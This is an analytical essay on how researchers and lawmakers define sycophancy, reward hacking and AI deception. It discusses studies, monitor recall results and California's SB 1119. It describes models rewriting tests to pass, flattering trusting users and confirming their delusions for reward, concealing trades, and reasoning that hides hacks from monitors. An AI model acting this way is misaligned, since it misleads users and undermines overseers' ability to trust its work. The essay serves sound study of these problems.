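Someone who only wants a convention can accept most of this and carry on, since a convention only has to be clear and useful.

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap described how scientists make such definitions by replacing a vague everyday concept with a similar one that is more exact, more fruitful and preferably simple. For example, people once counted whales as fish. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales. They accepted a looser match with ordinary usage because they could make more generalisations about the remaining animals.

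Philosophers now call the deliberate improvement of concepts "conceptual engineering". Sally Haslanger applied the approach to gender and race in 2000, asking which concepts would best serve the fight against injustice rather than which ones people already had. For "sycophancy", this means deciding what the word is for before deciding what it covers. A developer who wants to stop models from giving wrong medical answers under pressure can ignore warm language, but a psychologist who studies dependence on chatbots has to consider it.

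P. F. Strawson argued against Carnap that a philosopher who replaces a concept has changed the subject. Researchers could do the same with sycophancy if they restricted the word to abandoning correct answers. A developer could then truthfully advertise a model as having no sycophancy even though it flattered its users, and buyers who understood the word in its ordinary sense would be misled. The separate labels that Ye and colleagues recommend would avoid this, because "explicit sycophancy on verifiable positions" is too awkward for anyone to confuse with the everyday word.

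Experts are well placed to judge whether a definition serves a given purpose, but they have no special right to choose the purpose. A poll of 106 researchers that doesn't specify a purpose may combine answers from people who had different purposes in mind.

### Two things called reward hacking

Readers can usually tell from a reply alone whether it is flattering. Reward hacking is harder to identify because researchers use the term in two senses, one of which depends on the model's history.

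In one sense, a model hacks its reward by exploiting a fault in the signal that trained it. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, use the term for behaviour that raises the proxy reward, which is the score used in training, while lowering the true reward, which stands for what the developers want. If a model learns to do a instead of b, this means

R_proxy(a) > R_proxy(b), but R_true(a) < R_true(b)

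Nobody can check the first inequality from a transcript alone, because the proxy reward belongs to the training process.

In the other sense, a model games a task given in its prompt. For example, a programmer asks it to fix some code so that the tests pass, and it rewrites the tests instead. Anyone who reads the request and the edits can tell what happened, whatever rewards the model received in training.

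Exploiting a faulty reward and cheating on tests often occur together, because the reward can teach a model to cheat, but either can occur without the other. If people who rate a chatbot's replies mistakenly reward flattery, a model that learns to flatter has exploited a faulty reward without cheating on any visible task. Conversely, researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that training a model on documents about reward hacking could make it more inclined to hack, although that training involved no reward. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, calls cheating on its tests "reward hacking" but points out that the models receive no reward for their scores there. It treats the cheating as evidence of what they learned in training, which is often reasonable, but the cheating could have another cause.

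The right remedy depends on the cause. If a faulty reward taught the model to rewrite tests, the developer should repair the reward, but that repair may do very little if the model learned to cheat in some other way.

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) chose a broad definition of reward hacking that includes behaviour outside training. They combined parts of 11 public datasets, with 92,761 rows in all, and sorted the behaviour into six categories, including sycophancy and deception. They asked language models to detect reward hacking in 5,021 written replies and records of tool use, excluding the sycophancy examples. The two best models that completed the whole test classified about 93% of the cases correctly. They could do this from the transcripts because the definition doesn't depend on how the model that wrote them was trained. Under the definition based on a faulty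 training reward, the correct answer for many of the same transcripts would be "unknown".

An expert survey on reward hacking would have the same problem. Experts who use the broad definition would say that an agent that rewrites its tests is reward hacking, while those who use the training-based definition should ask to see the training record. If the questionnaire doesn't let them answer "it depends", their disagreement over the definition will look like a disagreement about the case.

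### Deception with and without a deceiver

Definitions of deception differ over what has to happen inside the system. Park and colleagues define AI deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Shkolnikov (2026) notes in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that this definition doesn't require an AI to have beliefs or goals, so it can cover bluffing at poker and sycophancy. Thormann's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* starts from the traditional definition of human deception, which requires someone to intentionally cause a belief that they know or believe to be false.

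Shkolnikov uses two coins to show that a purely behavioural label such as "deceit" can fit behaviour produced by chance. One coin decides whether a system trades on inside information, and the other decides whether it admits to doing so. The system will trade and conceal the trade a quarter of the time (½ × ½). The record then looks like deceit, although the second coin was as likely to land on "admit" as on "conceal".

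A better test is whether a model prefers a false report only when it brings an advantage. For example, denying a trade that took place protects the profit, but confessing to one that never happened gains nothing. If a model prefers the false denial but not the false confession, the advantage of misleading somebody is probably part of the cause. In Shkolnikov's experiments on two families of openly available models, some deceptive-looking behaviour occurred without the supposed mechanism, but in other tests the models' preference for a deceptive answer depended on what the recipient knew.

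Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads birds by looking like a stick. A dog may whine as if it needed the toilet, then play in the garden, because it has learned that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model whose developers trained it to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably resembles the dog more than the poker player. A single transcript is rarely enough to tell which it resembles, because researchers have to change what the other party knows and see whether the behaviour changes.

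Definitions that require beliefs are also hard to apply, because philosophers disagree about whether language models have any. Thormann defines belief-like and desire-like states by what they do. Together, they steer a system towards actions that would achieve what it "desires" if what it "believes" were true. Thormann accepts that even a thermostat meets this definition. Thormann also suggests that a model trained to please users might benefit from a false belief-like state in which all their ideas are brilliant. Its praise would then be wrong but sincere in this limited sense, so a definition that requires the speaker to know the praise is false wouldn't count it as deception.

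The two definitions suit different kinds of work. Someone who wants to list the ways AI can mislead the public has good reason to include flattery and fraud, whatever goes on inside the model. Smith and colleagues want to detect models that might outwit their developers, so they leave sycophancy out. They reason that developers can measure sycophancy from behaviour and reduce it with ordinary training, while a model that deceives strategically might adapt to the tests. If experts voted between the two definitions, the result would only reflect which kind of work more of them do.

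### Role play

An actor who plays a liar on stage isn't lying to the audience. Language models readily play roles, and researchers ask them to do so in many experiments on deception.

Smith and colleagues discuss an example from MASK, an honesty benchmark, in which the model is instructed to play an agent who guards secret documents under the White House and knows about an incident there. The president arrives and asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, and also described its own ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins. MASK classifies the answer as dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the instructions. But these physical details suggest that the model was writing fiction, and the user presumably knew that no president was there.

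Other evidence supports the same conclusion. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had most likely written such instructions, it commonly guessed an AI safety researcher or an engineer, but it rarely guessed this for instructions from real applications. When they told it to stop playing a role, it almost always did. In another experiment, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, and found it hard to get Gemini to abandon that identity. They think the instruction may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its false answers about its identity weren't lies.

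This evidence has limits, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. Asking a model whether a scene is realistic may prompt doubts that it didn't have while playing the scene. Role play can also cause harm. If a company tells its chatbot to play a doctor and a customer believes the chatbot is one, that belief is false regardless of who assigned the role. Shkolnikov usefully distinguishes deceptive behaviour from the source of the goal behind it. The chatbot may deceive the customer to pursue a goal that came entirely from the company.

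Experts who read only the agent's answer to the president could give opposite labels even if they agree on what deception is, because one may assume the audience is the president while another assumes it is the person who typed the prompt.

### One reply with several labels

An example from Biddulph and Carroll shows how much a label can depend on information outside the reply. A user wonders whether the new streetlights contain cameras that watch their every move. The model calls the user's intuition "exceptionally perceptive", cites a 2023 study on cameras in streetlights and tells the user to trust their instincts. Suppose the study doesn't exist and nobody is watching the user.

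Most experts would presumably call the reply sycophantic. The table shows how three other labels change when invented facts are added. Each row adds its fact to the bare transcript unless it refers to the training described in the second row.

| What the expert also knows | Exploits a faulty training reward | Deception by behaviour | Deception by belief and goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
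| Training rewarded agreement with trusting users, and the model now regularly misleads them | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Same training, and its reasoning treats the study as real | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same training, and its reasoning says that the idea is false but that this user will believe it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No reward ever favoured agreement, and the model picked up the habit from ordinary text | No | Unknown | Unknown |
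| The user had asked for a paranoid character's lines in a play | Unknown | No | No |

The behavioural definition of deception doesn't settle the first row because it requires a systematic pattern, which one reply can't show. The reply in the last row isn't sycophantic either, since the user wanted dialogue, not an opinion. No row describes a model gaming a visible task. That would change if the prompt said the user would score the answer out of five and the model flattered the user to get a five.

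The rows about reasoning depend on the assumption that the written reasoning shows what produced the reply. Smith and colleagues think that an explicit plan to deceive is usually good evidence in current models, but they warn against treating its absence as evidence of honesty. A model can mislead without writing down a plan, and anyone who labels cases only by their written reasoning will count these cases as harmless.

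If the vignettes included facts about a model's training and reasoning, experts would probably agree more on how to classify its behaviour. But the resulting definition would be hard to apply to an ordinary chat log, which contains no training record and often no reasoning. A definition based only on the output would be easier to apply, but it would give the same label to models that need different fixes.

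### A broad and a narrow definition of one hack

The streetlight example comes from an experiment, published in November 2026, in which the choice of definition changed the results. Biddulph and Carroll simulated users who ask whether a delusional idea is true. Notes on past conversations show whether each user is trusting or sceptical of AI. A model is rewarded for answering sceptical users sensibly and agreeing with trusting ones, so it can raise its score by singling out trusting users and confirming their delusions.

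Biddulph and Carroll optimised the same model in two ways. Reinforcement learning gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the reward. In prompt optimisation, a second model repeatedly rewrites the first one's instructions for the same purpose. Another language model, the monitor, then read the trained model's reasoning or the optimised instructions and judged whether the text revealed the hack. The monitor's recall is the share of hacking replies for which it judged that the text did.

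Under the narrow definition, the text has to mention both parts of the strategy, which are sorting users by trust and treating them differently. The broad definition also counts any stated intention to agree for a reason unrelated to the truth, such as a policy of agreeing with everybody.

Recall was 0.45 under the broad definition for the reinforcement-learning models that hacked most often, in 80–100% of the cases where they could. Biddulph and Carroll report that it "drops significantly" under the narrow definition, because the reasoning rarely described the full strategy. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph's account of an earlier version of the study, also says that these models very rarely mentioned treating users differently because of the users' trust. For the optimised instructions, the narrow definition reduced recall only modestly when hacking was frequent.

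The broad definition was also hard to apply. Biddulph and Carroll used GPT-5 as the monitor and repeated some of its work with Claude Opus 5. The two models' labels differed on 35 of 91 samples of reasoning from this experiment (38.5%). In 28 of the 35, one label was "no hack" and the other was the kind of agreement that only the broad definition counts. Under the narrow definition both labels would mean "no", so those 28 disagreements would disappear. The other seven would remain, along with any cases in which both models labelled the sample a hack but differed over which kind. Biddulph and Carroll estimate that if Claude's labels were always right, the recall of 0.45 would rise to about 0.75.

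People found these cases difficult too. Two annotators labelled 15 samples of reasoning from this experiment, and their kappa was only 0.33, compared with 0.85 over all 120 items in the study. One thought that a single sample revealed the hack, and the other thought four did. These figures are rough because there were only 15 samples. The difficult cases included reasoning in which the model noted the user's trust and then agreed, without saying that the trust was the reason.

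Biddulph and Carroll prefer the broad definition because it matches their measure of hacking, which counts any agreement with a trusting user's delusion. Some of the optimised instructions told the model to agree with everyone. Under the narrow definition, spotting that policy would not count as a success for the monitor, although the replies would still count as hacks. This is a good reason to use the broad definition in their main comparison, in which instructions revealed frequent hacking more often than reasoning did. Someone worried about models that pick out credulous people would need the narrow definition and a different measure of hacking. For instance, they could give the model the same question once with a trusting history and once with a sceptical one, and count only the cases in which the answer changes.

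A panel of experts could say which definition better fits the phrase "targeted sycophancy", and the word "targeted" is a reason to prefer the narrow one. But a developer who reads that a monitor catches 45% of hacks needs to know what it was meant to detect, and they wouldn't learn that from the panel's preference.

### Defining sycophancy by what it does

A definition can also refer to the effect on the user instead of the model's workings. The March 2026 version of California's SB 1119, for example, defined "excessively sycophantic" behaviour by its likely effect on a user's autonomy. The streetlight reply would qualify if replies like it made users less able to judge the danger they were in, which an experiment could test.

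Defining sycophancy by its effect on people's decisions moves part of the question from opinion to evidence, but the effect alone can't distinguish sycophancy from other faults. False statements and endless notifications also impair decisions. The effect may also depend on the user, since the same praise might mislead a lonely teenager and merely amuse a confident one. People also disagree about what autonomy requires, much as Gallie's disputants disagree about democracy. For example, they may disagree about whether a user who happily asks a chatbot about every decision is exercising autonomy or losing it.

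The final law doesn't define sycophancy. SB 1119 became Chapter 190 of the Statutes of 2026 on 10 September (CalMatters, 2026), and the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) no longer includes "excessively sycophantic" among its defined terms. The wording about autonomy remains in the definition of a "dark pattern", a design choice with the substantial effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". California's consumer privacy law already defined dark patterns in almost the same words.

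From 1 July 2027, companies that let children use companion chatbots must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbots from "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". This rule is about conduct, so praise can break it without impairing anyone's decisions. It is also much narrower than the experts' idea of sycophancy. It clearly covers calling a frightened child "exceptionally perceptive", but not agreeing that the streetlights are watching, which is surely the more dangerous part of the reply. Other parts of the law might cover that, because they require companies to assess the risk of several kinds of harm, including severe and foreseeable psychological harm to a reasonable child, and take steps to reduce it.

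Consequences matter less in the final law than in an earlier version summarised by CalMatters, which would have given companies a general duty to ensure that their chatbots posed no unreasonable risk of such harm to minors. The legislature removed this duty but kept the risk assessments and a list of forbidden conduct. A rule about conduct is easier to check because an auditor can read transcripts without waiting to see whether minors are harmed. But the auditor still has to decide how much praise is "disproportionate", which the law doesn't define.

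Researchers' definitions may influence that decision. Companies must cite the public benchmarks and research they consulted when developing their evaluations, and a company that relied only on public benchmarks must explain why it did nothing else. But a benchmark that counts how often a chatbot abandons its answers would help little with a rule about flattery, even if every sycophancy researcher agreed that it measured sycophancy. A child who sues under the law, or a parent suing on the child's behalf, must show that a violation caused actual harm, so the courts will need evidence of how the chatbot's replies affected that child.
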